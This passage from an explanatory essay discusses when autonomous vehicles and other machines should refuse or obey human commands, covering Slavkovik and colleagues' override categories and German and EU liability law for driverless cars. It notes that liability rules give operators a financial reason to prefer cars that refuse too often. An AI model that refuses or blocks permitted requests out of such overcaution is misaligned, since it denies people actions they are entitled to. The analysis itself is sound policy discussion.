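| Unsafe for others | People are standing in the way | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Driving off-road would damage the taxi | In an emergency |
| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | The passenger wants an illegal U-turn | Yes |
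| Inefficient | The taxi is due to collect someone else | In an emergency |

The distinction between risk to the user and risk to other people is the most useful part. A surgeon or a passenger can accept a risk to themselves, but bystanders have not consented and cannot object. To override a refusal, the user must accept liability and show that she has the authority. If the refusal rests on a law or an ethical norm, the user and the machine must also go through a structured dialogue.

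The categories often overlap on the road, because most traffic laws exist to protect other people. An illegal U-turn may endanger nobody on an empty street, but it is also unsafe for others when made in front of a cyclist. The taxi would have to check for danger to others first and let the passenger override the law only if it found none.

Slavkovik and colleagues are also not quite consistent about danger to the user. Their table lets users override refusals made for their own safety, yet in one example they say a blind owner should have no power to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the owner doesn't know about the car and so can't knowingly accept the risk. Whether the user can knowingly accept the risk would be a better test than who is in danger. It would also make the explanation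 part of the override, since a person who has heard the reason for a refusal is better able to accept the risk.

Explanations would also help honest operators find faults. If a flight computer pushed the nose down and displayed "angle of attack 50 degrees", a pilot in level cruise would know at once that a sensor was wrong. But in a vehicle the reason has to fit into a few words, and a passenger in a smoke-filled car has no time for a structured dialogue, so the maker would have to settle most of the arguments in advance.

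Slavkovik and colleagues describe three ways a machine can decide which commands to question. It can use a fixed list, follow a sequence of checks when some threshold is reached, or learn from experience after examining a random selection of commands. A fixed list has the same strengths and gaps as the hardcoded headlight rule. Learning from experience would be a poor choice for a vehicle, because early on it would let dangerous commands through unexamined.

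### Liability after obeying and after refusing

German law is among the more developed on this. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out who pays if, for example, a driverless car obeys a remote supervisor's instruction and injures a pedestrian.

- The keeper, usually the company that runs the car, is liable without having done anything wrong. A software fault generally does not count as force majeure, the only excuse. The pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, up to a limit of 10 million euros for injuries, twice the usual one.
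- The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. A human driver is in a worse position, because the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless he proves otherwise.
- The manufacturer is liable if the car was defective. A new EU directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. It should also make a defect easier to prove when the technology is very complex.

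Victims get paid fairly reliably, but insurers may bear the cost of manufacturers' errors, which gives manufacturers less reason to correct them. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that insurers often fail to recover the money from manufacturers, because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited.

The keeper can be liable in the same way if the car refuses an instruction and someone is hurt as a result, for example when the car stops in its lane and another vehicle hits it. A passenger burned because the car would not leave a wildfire would probably have a claim too, though a court might have to decide whether the injury came from the car's operation or only from the fire. But the keeper's strict liability covers only injury and property damage, so a passenger who misses a flight would need another basis for a claim, such as the contract.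 A patient whose ambulance arrived late would struggle to prove that the delay made a difference. Companies that run driverless cars therefore have a financial reason to prefer cars that refuse too often over cars that obey too often.

If a passenger accepted liability on a screen, as Slavkovik and colleagues propose, an injured bystander could still claim against the keeper. At most, the acceptance would help the keeper recover the money from the passenger. It would mean little if the passenger was a child, and a drunk adult could dispute it afterwards.

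With ordinary cars, the incentive is the opposite. The UN rules for driver-assistance systems, as published by EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver, although they acknowledge that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better. The driver is usually to blame if a car responds to a full press of the accelerator and hits a house, but the manufacturer is probably to blame if the car ignores a press that the driver needed. Airliner makers are in a similar position. After a deliberate crash, the airline compensates the passengers' families, but if a crash happened because the aircraft wrongly locked out its pilots, the airline would also try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

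Product liability could gradually change this. Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and those expectations rise as protections become common. Once most cars ignore a spoken request to turn off the headlights at speed, a manufacturer will find it harder to defend a car that carries it out.
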